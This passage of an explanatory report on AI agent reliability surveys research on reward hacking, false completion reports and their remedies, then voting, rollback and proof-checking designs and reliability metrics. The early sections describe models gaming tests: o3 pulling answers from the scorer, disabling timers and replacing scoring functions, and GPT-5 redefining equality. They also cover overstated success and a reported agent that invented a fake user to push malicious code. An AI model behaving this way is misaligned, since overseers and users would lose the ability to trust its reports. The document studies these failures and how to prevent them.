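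*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the non-profit evaluator METR, reports many cases of reward hacking by OpenAI's model o3. One task asked for a fast numerical program and compared its output with a known answer. o3 wrote code that searched the running scoring program for the answer that program had already computed, and returned it. The code also disabled a step that the timer depended on, so o3's program appeared to produce the correct answer almost instantly. On another task, o3 replaced the scoring function with one that always reported success.

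How often o3 reward hacked depended heavily on the task. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, its broad collection of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it was more than 43 times as common, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually did it in every run. METR suggests this is because o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, but the tasks may also be harder, and the harness was different. METR's monitor was crude and may have missed cases.

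Misunderstanding of the task does not explain these results. When METR showed o3 its own plan for the numerical program and asked whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. Instructions also made little difference. On one task, o3 planned a reward hack in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when told not to cheat, and 95% when told to use only methods that the designer probably intended. METR ran each wording 20 times, so 80% and 95% differ by only three runs. METR paid human testers more for higher scores, but knows of only one case in which a tester did something similar.

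Researchers often can't tell whether a high score comes from a clever solution or from a hack. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) avoids this problem by making honest success impossible. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini took coding tasks from two existing benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written specification. For example, a function that should return 2 must return 3 to pass. They told eight models to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so any pass violates the instructions.

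GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible versions of SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value was wrong, and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of the shorter, single-function problems with one wrong value. Claude models mostly edited the tests, against instructions. GPT-5 and o3 also used less visible methods, such as code that recognised the test inputs, or a redefined "equals" that made every comparison return true.

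Unlike METR, Zhong and colleagues found a prompt that greatly reduced cheating. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's violation rate fell from 92% with the loosest prompt to 1% with the strictest, and o3's fell from above 85% to 33%. METR's prompts mostly forbade cheating, whereas Zhong's strictest prompt told the model to stop and explain which tests were flawed, which gave it another way to finish. That may account for the difference, though the tasks also differed. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording only lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%.

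Giving the models a formal exit reduced violations more. When a model could submit a phrase that flagged the task for a human and ended the run, GPT-5's violation rate on those tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The exit serves the same purpose in a software task as credit for "I don't know" does in an exam, and here it worked without retraining. Hiding the tests brought violations close to zero for every model, but the models then did worse on the ordinary versions of the tasks because they had also lost useful feedback.

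None of these experiments examines the training itself. METR notes that its evaluations give o3 no reward, so the behaviour must come from something o3 learned earlier, presumably in training environments that resembled the tests. Rogero describes more direct evidence from a 2026 study by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research. They fine-tuned o3 on statements about what users, developers and the grader each wanted, then put those wishes in conflict. The further training had progressed, the more strongly o3 sided with the grader.

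### False reports of completion

Graders also score an agent's closing message. If a grader cannot check the work behind it, "the totals agree" will score higher than "I ran out of time before adding them up", whether or not they do agree.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) gives a small example in which a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its working notes that the counts might not be exact. In the letter, it still put a number in brackets after each sentence, (12), (18), (12), as if it had counted the words, and the first number was wrong. A reader or grader who trusted the numbers would have passed the letter.

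The Reddit complaints don't show how common such false reports are. Transluce, an AI research organisation, searched records of real coding sessions in August 2026 for agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. According to Rogero, it found high rates of both, and nearly 2% of the sessions contained a flagrant or highly consequential case. Such cases may be easier to find in coding than in a set of accounts, because a failed test often exposes a false claim.

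The kind of task seems to matter as well. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), a summary of METR's report on AI companies' internal agents, describes agents making critical errors, justifying doing an easier version of the task, and overclaiming what they had done on tasks where they couldn't improve their work step by step against a score. The second camp would expect this, because such tasks are the hardest to grade in training. But the summary is a second-hand account and gives no rates, and agents could do worse on these tasks simply because the tasks are harder.

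To reduce false reports, OpenAI trains a model's reporting separately from its answers. After answering, the model receives a system message requesting a confession, in which it lists every explicit and implied instruction, assesses whether its answer complied with each, and notes any doubtful decisions. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. That score never affects the reward for the main answer, so a model that took a shortcut loses none of that reward by admitting it. OpenAI compares this to an anonymous tip line that pays wrongdoers for reporting themselves and lets them keep what they gained.

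OpenAI tried the method on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, using tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. Averaged over these tests, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess it 4.4% of the time. OpenAI's wording suggests that this is a share of all responses. If so, the share of violations that the model failed to confess must be higher. For example, if it had broken instructions in 22% of its responses, it would have failed to confess a fifth of those violations.

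In a second, harder test of the idea, OpenAI deliberately used a weak model to grade both the answers and the confessions. As the second camp would predict, the answers' accuracy rose when measured by the weak grader and fell when measured by a stronger one. The confessions, however, became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly every violation. OpenAI's explanation is that a true account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a consistent false one.

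A commenter on LessWrong, in *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, agrees that this is probably true today but doubts that it will last. Checking a confession that reads "this is fine" takes as much work as checking the answer, so a grader that can't check the answer can't reliably check the confession. OpenAI calls the work a small proof of concept and stresses that confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it. In most of the missed violations, the model had misread an ambiguous instruction or had not noticed a mistake. A confession could therefore show the treasurer that nobody added up the totals, but it would probably not reveal a payment that the model had garbled without any sign of it in its working.

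### Repairing the grader

If bad grading causes these failures, repairing the grader during training should remove them, and sometimes it does. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work in changing environments, reports that one agent learned during training to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code. This overwhelmed the language model judging the outputs, which then passed work that should have failed. After the researchers added one general check on style, the trick stopped working, and they saw no further reward hacking in that setting.

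A lasting fix can take a lot of work, as a larger trial by the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models shows. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes how the team trained a model to repair software, with a set of tests as the grader. The team first closed the obvious loopholes by deleting later versions of the code from each project's history and cutting off network access where a task did not need it. Tampering with the tests then no longer helped, since runs that tried it passed less often than average. Looking up the published solution still helped, with 72% of the runs that did so passing, against 60% overall, though only 4.3% of runs did it.

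The team then added a monitor that read the full record of each run and reduced the reward when it found a known kind of shortcut. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent searched new runs for shortcuts the monitor had missed, and the team added those to the monitor's list. The table averages the results over three versions of SWE-bench. The last row is the sum of the two rows above it.

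| Share of tasks | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The first two rows are the best evidence for the view that the failures can be repaired. Shortcuts nearly vanished and honest passes rose by half, presumably because the model now earned its reward by learning to repair software. But the monitor used in training also produced these measurements. It would count a shortcut that was not on its list as an honest pass, so 0.6% is a lower bound on the shortcut rate.

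The last row points to a difficulty like the one Kalai and colleagues describe. A developer who looked only at the ordinary pass rate would have seen it drop by almost eight points after the repair, and a public leaderboard that counts only passes would rank the worse-trained model higher.

The Qwen Team takes the second view. It calls reward hacking an inevitable result of continued optimisation against an imperfect objective, and concludes that "no fixed reward function can remain effective" as models improve. It argues that a training signal needs to be cheap, true to what the user wants, and hard to exploit, and that each existing kind of grader lacks one of these. Software tests are cheap and fairly hard to exploit, but check only a small part of what the user wants. Language model judges check more, but a stronger model learns to exploit them. Human experts meet the last two requirements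 but cost far too much to score millions of attempts. The team is generalising from experience with coding and offers no proof. It also leaves open how fast graders have to improve, and a developer who keeps revising them may stay ahead for a long time.

Fixing a grader can stop exploits from earning reward without removing a model's tendency to attempt them. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) tested agents on software tasks that take many hours, with graders hardened against tampering. On 15 of the 20 tasks that the researchers audited, at least one run attempted an exploit, but none of the attempts earned any reward. The attempts used between 5% and 45% of the tokens of an honest run. The models had learned this behavior in earlier training. Further training against graders this robust should make the attempts rarer, because they would go unrewarded, but a customer who uses the same model with a weaker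 check does not have the protection of a robust grader.

Some evidence suggests that training can remove a failure in some tasks but leave it in others. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in the company's production training environments. As Rogero summarises it, learning to reward hack made a model much more likely to deceive, to disrupt monitors and to sabotage safety research, although nobody had rewarded it for those things. Anthropic then trained the model on human ratings of its answers. The bad behaviour disappeared from casual chat, where people can easily judge an answer, but persisted in more complex tasks.

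A less intuitive remedy, "inoculation prompting", did better in the same study. The developer tells the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable. When the model does so, it is following instructions, so training no longer strengthens a habit of defying them. Rogero notes that why this works is not well understood and that later research has found gaps in it. Even so, the damage shrank while the graders stayed as imperfect as before. This counts against the strongest version of the second camp's argument, because it means a flawed grader does not by itself determine what a model learns from it.

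When a monitor catches a hack in training, METR recommends that the developer correct the scoring function instead of penalising the model, because a penalty tied to the monitor also favours any hack the monitor misses. The Qwen Team used penalties and kept updating its list to compensate. Nobody has yet compared the two approaches on the same model.

Together, these trials support the repair camp's view for work whose result a grader can check closely, which includes most of the treasurer's merge. A training grader could compare every line of the merged ledger with the original and give no reward for an invented balancing entry. The trials give much less support for work such as summarizing the year's spending for the board, where no program can distinguish a fair summary from a flattering one and a human reader may not notice the difference.

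### Whether stronger models exploit graders more

The best-known recent warning from the second camp came from Paul Christiano, who developed the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), published by Forbes Australia, reports that he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called that technique a temporary fix because training rewards a model for a high score and never directly for helping anyone. They said models are learning to game the scoring.

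Christiano's example was a Claude agent that posted malicious code on the software site GitHub during an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. When the project's maintainers stood in its way, it invented another user to vouch for the code. So misreporting can extend to people outside the task, but one case is not enough to tell how common such behaviour is. The forecast of a takeover also rests on many further assumptions about what future models will be able to do.

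Christiano's position on graders is more moderate. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, an interview published the same week, summarises it as the view that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control. He recently joined OpenAI's board, though he gave the interview as a private citizen. Someone deciding whether to delegate bookkeeping this year could accept all of this and still side with the repair camp, since the two camps differ most about models that don't exist yet.

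In measurements of existing models, integrity failures sometimes rise with capability and sometimes fall. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally violated the specification more often, but newer Claude models did so less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Rogero collects several results from 2026. The software company Cursor reported that exploits generally rise with capability, except among GPT models. On the benchmark SpecBench, more capable models showed less reward hacking. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested on the same set of software tasks, so it did not treat the scores as a sound measure of the model's ability.

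Developers' choices may explain much of this variation. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* reports that what the company calls biased reasoning has decreased across successive production models, and tentatively attributes the decrease to updated training environments. It also acknowledges that checks before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as the company later found, and that reward hacking is becoming harder to reduce in training.

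A model's capability also matters only in relation to the task. Rogero reports a 2026 benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which models that did not reward hack on standard tasks sometimes did so on harder versions. A model has little to gain from a shortcut when honest work is the easiest way to a high score. This is true more often for a more capable model, but customers then give it harder jobs. A clean record on small ledgers is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave on one it can't finish.

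## The view that a sound system can be built from an unreliable model

A treasurer can't retrain a language model, but can decide what happens to its output. On the engineering view, fixing the model matters less than building a system around it that rejects bad outputs before they take effect, however often the model produces them. Engineers do this by having several copies of the model vote, undoing any change that fails a check, or requiring a proof that a program can verify.

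### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Computers of the early 1950s ran on thousands of vacuum tubes, any of which could misfire. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1952) worked out how to get dependable results from such parts. His basic idea was to run three copies of a machine on the same input and send their results to a "majority organ", a component that outputs whatever result at least two of the three produce.

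If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, and the majority organ itself fails with probability ε, the result is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

The last bracket is the chance that at least two of the three copies are wrong. With a perfect majority organ, copies that are each wrong 1% of the time produce a wrong majority only 0.03% of the time. Von Neumann had to build the organ from the same unreliable parts as everything else. He showed that repeated voting can then hold the error rate close to ε, but only if ε is below 1/6. Above that, errors grow from stage to stage until the output is no better than a coin toss. Voting is easier to make reliable in a harness, because an ordinary program counts the votes and practically never miscounts.

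Redundancy required far too many parts to be practical in 1952. Tripling the parts at every stage would take about 2 × 10⁷⁶ components for a calculation 160 steps deep. A design with fewer parts, which carried each signal on a bundle of wires, still needed 14,000 wires per bundle for a machine with 2,500 tubes to run eight hours between errors. Both designs rely on errors being independent. Von Neumann therefore shuffled the wires in each bundle, and warned that errors could otherwise amplify instead of cancelling. He also assumed that every part always fails at the same rate, an assumption he called "unrealistic".

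### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, using a system called MAKER. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would typically make a mistake within the first thousand or so.

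MAKER gives each move to a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model. The copy receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and it returns the next move and the resulting position. The harness keeps querying new copies until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, then passes the position from that answer to the next step.

Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and, as the worst case, that all the wrong votes agree with each other. Any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead has a mirror image that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The mirror image is less likely by a factor of

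r = ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ

The chance of accepting a wrong answer is therefore r/(1 + r), which is approximately r when r is small. The probability that a task of s steps finishes without an error is (1 + r)⁻ˢ.

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, r is (1/99)³, or about one in a million. Over 1,048,575 steps, that gives an average of 1.1 errors and about a 34% chance of none. With k = 4, r is 99 times smaller and the chance of a perfect run rises to 99%, for about a third more calls to the model. The required lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only slightly more voting. Splitting the task into single moves is essential. If each copy had to produce 1,000 moves at once, two copies would hardly ever agree on all of them, and by Meyerson and colleagues' formula the cost would rise more than 10,000-fold.

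GPT-4.1 mini was more than 99% accurate, with an error rate of around one in a thousand on answers of normal length, so k = 3 was enough. The harness also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because such answers often come from faulty reasoning. MAKER completed the puzzle without error. Cognizant (2025), the company whose laboratory led the work, describes the approach as "scaling reliability instead of model size".

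The puzzle suits voting unusually well because the prompt supplies the strategy, the steps are nearly all alike, and answers can be compared by exact match. Two fair summaries of a charity's spending would almost never match word for word, so another model would have to judge whether they agree. Meyerson and colleagues tried a less scripted task, in which the agents also decided how to split up a multiplication. Voting raised the success rate to 100% on five-digit numbers and about 95% on six-digit ones. These results are promising, but the task is still very different from office work.

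### Errors that the votes share

The formula assumes that every step is equally hard. Suppose instead that on one step in 10,000 all the votes share the same error. A task as long as MAKER's would contain about 105 such steps, and voting would fail on them whatever the value of k.

Voting also fails when the problem is milder. If the model gives the right answer to some step 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, r is greater than 1. The wrong answer then wins the vote 77% of the time at k = 3 and 98% at k = 10, so extra votes make the result worse. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a similar design meant for businesses, lists independent errors as its first assumption and justifies it by using different random seeds. But a new seed only changes which answer the software draws, not the model's probabilities, which favour the wrong answer on a hard step.

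Meyerson and colleagues looked for shared errors before the full run. They ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps and found none that it got wrong both times. This suggests that shared errors are not common, but if one step in 10,000 had such an error, a sample of this size would miss it more than a third of the time. In the full run, a few steps had much higher error rates than the rest, for no apparent reason. One of these, step 10,241, took 18 votes. In the wrong answers that the paper prints, the model treated the bottom disk on one peg as the top one and so made the same illegal move, but it wrote the resulting position in two different ways, which split the wrong votes.

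Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried step-by-step voting on a harder puzzle, in which two rows of checkers must swap places. When an answer needed a three-vote lead to be accepted, OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of runs with 11 checkers a side, 16% with 12 and none with 13, although the 13-checker version takes only 195 moves. The errors were concentrated in a few steps that the model got wrong more than half the time, usually because it dropped one checker from a long row of identical ones.

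As a remedy, they had the model predict eight moves ahead whenever the first votes disagreed, and also counted predictions made from the previous position. This raised success with 13 checkers to 76%, but used nearly five times as many tokens. The method can't help when the first votes are unanimous and wrong. Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models struggle with different steps, which suggests mixing models. That works less well where models share misconceptions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

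Voting also protects only the steps it is applied to. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had a small open model compute MD5, a kind of digital fingerprint, through 196 tool calls that each depended on the last. Voting among three copies removed most of the arithmetic errors. The remaining failures occurred mainly because the single agent in charge miscopied a number from one call to the next. Seven long runs skipped the same eight rounds of the calculation, which would be very unlikely if the errors were random.

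A ledger would have the same problem. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) uses a simple model in which the votes on an item are all right or all wrong together with probability ρ, and are independent otherwise. Adding votes then cannot bring the error rate below ρ times the error rate of a single vote. The paper's example is a ledger transaction that a language model gets wrong 5.5% of the time. With ρ = 0.12, voting cannot reduce the error rate below about 0.7%. In a ledger of 2,000 lines, that is about 13 wrong lines that look as well supported as the rest.

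### Accept or roll back

Voting can also discard right answers that the model has already found. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) examines samples from Llama-3-70B, a 2024 model, on mathematics problems. Increasing the number of samples per problem from 16 to 1,024 raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 80% to 95%, but the most common answer was right only about 60% of the time in both cases. A verifier that could recognise a right answer would select it even when it was not the most common one.

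Wanscher, Lorensen and colleagues (2026), in *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair*, built such a check for a browser extension that makes web pages easier to read for people with disabilities. The extension uses a language model to write new style rules for properties such as font size and contrast, and applies them on top of the page's own. In 100 trials with five small models and no check, 24 pages got better and 20 got worse, often because a change that fixed one problem caused another.

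The checked version counts the accessibility violations on the page as the browser displays it, applies the model's rules, and counts again. It keeps the change if the total has fallen and no new kind of violation has appeared. Otherwise it removes the new rules, which restores the original page exactly, and asks the model again, up to three times. The checked version therefore can't make a page worse on anything it measures, however bad the model is.

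Wanscher and colleagues tested this on 42 pages, after planting 57 violations in some of them. The checker found all 57 and raised no false alarms on the 12 clean pages. They then fed the loop deliberately harmful style rules, three times for each page, and it rejected all 126. But these rules came from stub generators, simple programs that stood in for a language model. The result shows that the accept rule works as designed, but not how often a real model would offer a repair worth accepting, or whether the checker measures the kinds of mistakes a real model would make.

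That second uncertainty matters more. The loop uses seven automated checks, while the researchers' list for judging pages by hand has 18 items. None of the seven tests for missing text, so a rule that hid a hard-to-read paragraph might count as an improvement. Wanscher and colleagues keep human spot checks for this reason.

An imperfect check also makes the model's quality matter. Suppose a check passes every good output and 5% of bad ones, and the harness keeps trying until an output passes. If 90% of the model's attempts are good, about 0.6% of the accepted outputs are bad. If only 10% are good, about 31% are bad. The claim that making the model more reliable hardly matters is therefore true only when the check catches almost every bad output.

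Rollback also works only for changes that can be undone. The treasurer's harness can write the merged ledger to a new file, compare it with the original line by line, and delete the new file if the two differ. It can't take back an email to a donor, and it usually can't take back a payment, so those must be checked before they are sent.

### Machine-checked proof

Mathematics has the strictest verifiers. Lean is a language for writing proofs, and its kernel, a small program, checks that every step follows from the rules. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) gives the example of a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, which contains the false line 2k + 2j = 2(k + j + 1). A tired reader could easily miss the extra 1, but a proof checker would reject the step. The paper also describes Hilbert, a system that combines Lean with models in four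 roles. It solves 99.2% of miniF2F, a standard set of competition-style problems.

The models in such a system can be wrong most of the time without a false proof getting through, because a proof checker rejects invalid proofs. When the models fail, the user sees that there is no accepted proof, instead of unknowingly receiving a wrong one.

Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik build a general theory of agent networks on this property. In their model, any part may fail to answer, but no part confirms a false claim. This lets them calculate what share of a task's claims will remain unresolved and which extra cross-checks would resolve more of them. They explicitly exclude confident wrong answers and failures that several parts share. The theory therefore gives good support to systems built around proof checkers, but much weaker support to systems in which one language model approves another's work.

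Even with a perfect checker, what someone has proved can differ from what they meant to prove. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik define "correct" by the standard the checker applies, and point out that a program can pass all its tests and still be wrong. For the ledger, a model could write a merging program together with a proof that its output always has the same total as its input. The proof would still be valid if the program lost one payment and invented another for the same amount. A better specification is that every original line appears exactly once, with nothing added, and that the lines are in date order. That rules out the invented payment, but the proof would also be valid for a file sorted by invoice date when the treasurer wanted it sorted by payment date.

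People using proofs therefore have to check the specification themselves. This is often worthwhile, since the specification here is one sentence and the program and proof could run to many pages. But nobody has a formal specification of a fair summary for the board, and no proof about a file can show that the receipts behind it are genuine.

### What the three views predict

The three views lead to different expectations on five testable questions. Most entries below are inferred from each view's arguments, because few supporters have made explicit forecasts.

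| Question | Failures follow from how models work | Failures come from training and grading | A sound system can contain them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does reliability rise with capability? | Errors become rarer but never reach zero | Yes where graders are good; stronger models may exploit weak ones more | It depends more on the checks than on the model |
| Do errors build up over long work? | Yes, since every step carries some risk | Less so once training rewards models for finding and fixing mistakes | Only where steps go unchecked or the votes share an error |
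| Can outside text be kept from giving orders? | Not while instructions and data share one stream of tokens | Better training makes successful attacks much rarer | The model can still be fooled, but the harness can block the resulting action |
| Do agents stay within their authorisation? | No direct prediction, though a written rule is only more text | Yes, if graders penalise overstepping as well as failure | Yes at limits the harness enforces; not reliably inside them |
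| Can checks catch errors in time? | Not reliably if the checker is a similar model | Models can learn to report their errors, or to fool the grader | Yes, for whatever a program or proof can specify |

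## Whether reliability rises with capability

An average success rate is a poor guide to which tasks a treasurer can safely delegate. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates the problem with ten tasks and four attempts at each. One model solves six of the tasks every time and never solves the other four. Another solves nine of the tasks at least once but none all four times. Both pass 24 of 40 attempts, or 60%. Once the treasurer knows which six tasks the first model can do, they can delegate those. They can't safely delegate anything to the second model, because it might fail at any task.

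Researchers separate the two cases by reporting pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. If a model solves every task with probability 0.8, independently each time, then over five attempts

pass@5 = 1 − 0.2⁵ = 0.9997

pass^5 = 0.8⁵ = 0.33

If a system always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest, its pass@k and pass^k are both 0.80. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, matters to someone who can make several attempts and has a verifier to pick out a good one. Someone who hands over the same job every month without checking it needs a high pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

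Real models fall between these extremes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It failed every time on another third, and its results varied on the rest.

### The Princeton metrics

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four dimensions, drawing on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill. Consistency means getting the same result from repeated runs. Robustness means coping with changes in wording or data format and with faulty tools. Predictability means that the agent's confidence shows when it is likely to fail. Safety means that the agent's failures do limited damage.

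For outcome consistency, they take the share p of successful runs on each task and average this quantity over all tasks:

(2p − 1)²

A task that the agent solves in four of five runs scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and one that it solves in three of five scores 0.04. A task scores 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails, because the metric measures only whether the outcome repeats. With five runs, an agent that has a 50% chance of success on each run scores 0.2 on average, so even very low scores need some caution.

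To measure calibration, they sort the results into groups by the agent's stated confidence:

1 − Σ (n/N) × |y − c|

Here n is the number of results in a group, N the total, y the group's success rate and c its average confidence. Suppose an agent states 90% confidence in 60 ledger jobs and gets 70% of them right, then states 60% confidence in 40 others and gets 60% right. It scores 1 − 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0 = 0.88.

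A well-calibrated agent can still be unhelpful. If it states 70% confidence in every job and gets 70% of them right, its calibration is perfect, but the treasurer can't tell which jobs to check. Discrimination measures how well the agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. If every success is paired with every failure, discrimination is the share of pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success. For example, if the successes had confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 and the failures 0.7 and 0.5, the agent ranked three of the four pairs correctly and scores 0.75. Guessing would score about 0.5.

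Robustness is the agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a rule violation and the average severity of those violations, where the worst kind counts as 1. An agent whose only violation was destroying the ledger in one job out of 50 would still score 0.98. Because a rare but severe failure lowers the score so little, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall average and recommend treating it as a hard constraint.

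### Two years of models

The Princeton group tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline and can change bookings or pay refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the group used only the other 26.

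Each model attempted every task five times. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each instruction. In further runs, the researchers gave tools a 20% chance of failing, or changed the names and formats of the data. They asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing, and used a language model to look for rule violations.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The parts moved differently:

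- Calibration improved noticeably, and Claude models did especially well.
- Recent models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation, which is bad news for anyone delegating bookkeeping.
- Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.
- Outcome consistency stayed low. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but carry them out in a different order.
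- Most models coped well with faulty tools and altered formats, but many still stumbled over a reworded request.

Rabanser and colleagues suspect that calibration and safety improved because developers trained for them, although they can't confirm this from outside the companies. If they are right, it supports the view that better training can remove many of the failures.

Low consistency is harder to interpret, because a model that fails a task every time gets a perfect consistency score on it. Suppose an old model always solves 10% of tasks, never solves 80%, and has an even chance on the rest. A new one always solves 50%, never solves 30%, and has an even chance on the other 20%. With five runs per task, the old model's expected consistency is 0.92 and the new one's is 0.84, although the treasurer could delegate five times as many tasks to the new one. This may partly explain why smaller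 models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest instead that larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more.

They acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover little of what agents do, that they used only one harness for each, and that a language model judging safety has its own reliability problems. Their choice of metrics is also partly subjective. They set the temperature to zero where they could, which reduces randomness in how the model picks each token and may make agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use.

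They also answer the objection that reliability needs no separate study because a capable enough model would be reliable anyway. They accept this for a model that never fails, but reply that current models are far from that point and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. The harder benchmarks matter less for delegation, because the treasurer's merge doesn't become harder when new benchmarks appear. Models could become reliable at it while still failing at the newest benchmarks. Testing whether they do requires results over time on tasks of known difficulty.

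### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's time horizon is such a measure. It is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds with a given probability. METR times skilled people on software tasks, runs models on the same tasks and fits a curve to each model's results:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for any other success rate is therefore

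h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's first figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply a β of about 0.8, and the same curve would put the 99% horizon at roughly half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result. The half minute is only an extrapolation, but it shows how much shorter a task has to be before the curve predicts dependable success.

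From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. With the larger set of tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, it doubled every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. METR finds very similar trends for the 50% and 80% horizons, and expects horizons at higher success rates to follow them. If so, models are also becoming more reliable at tasks of any fixed length, which is more hopeful than the Princeton results.

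The gap between the two horizons did widen for Claude Opus 4.6, which in early 2026 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of little more than one hour. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* found this odd, since the two had previously moved together. In a technical note that March, METR (2026) traced part of the gap to occasional failures on very easy tasks. These failures flatten the fitted curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. When METR counted every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the 80% horizon almost doubled, but the 50% horizon, which is the headline figure, fell to 9 hours.

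By then the tests were also too easy for the best models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on five of those, and none takes longer than 30 hours. When a model solves nearly every task, the results give little evidence of where it starts to fail, and a few tasks can change the estimate a lot. For example, leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to just over 7. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the set nearly saturated, and METR now describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol's frequent cheating made its horizon uncertain too.

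In METR's latest update, from November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that AI capabilities relevant to AI R&D are improving rapidly and "are getting harder to measure". According to a second-hand account, Faisal's (2026) *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the update includes longer tasks and puts GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at about a working week, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months.

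### Human reliability as the standard

A fixed threshold such as 80% or 99% may be the wrong standard, because people fail too. METR's note mentions research that puts human failure rates on trivial tasks between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100. At that rate, someone copying 2,000 ledger lines by hand would get 10 to 20 wrong. An alternative is to find the longest task on which a model succeeds more often than a person would. On very long and difficult tasks, a model might meet that standard with a success rate well below 80%.

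This seems fair to the models, since the treasurer must often choose between a model and a bookkeeper. But METR's testers don't represent the bookkeeper well. METR asked them to work as fast as they could, and compares them to new hires or freelancers, who lack a regular employee's background. An equal failure rate also isn't enough if the failures are different. A model may fail without giving any sign of it, while a bookkeeper who can't read a receipt will usually ask about it. The bookkeeper is also less likely to repeat in April a mistake that the treasurer noticed and explained in March.

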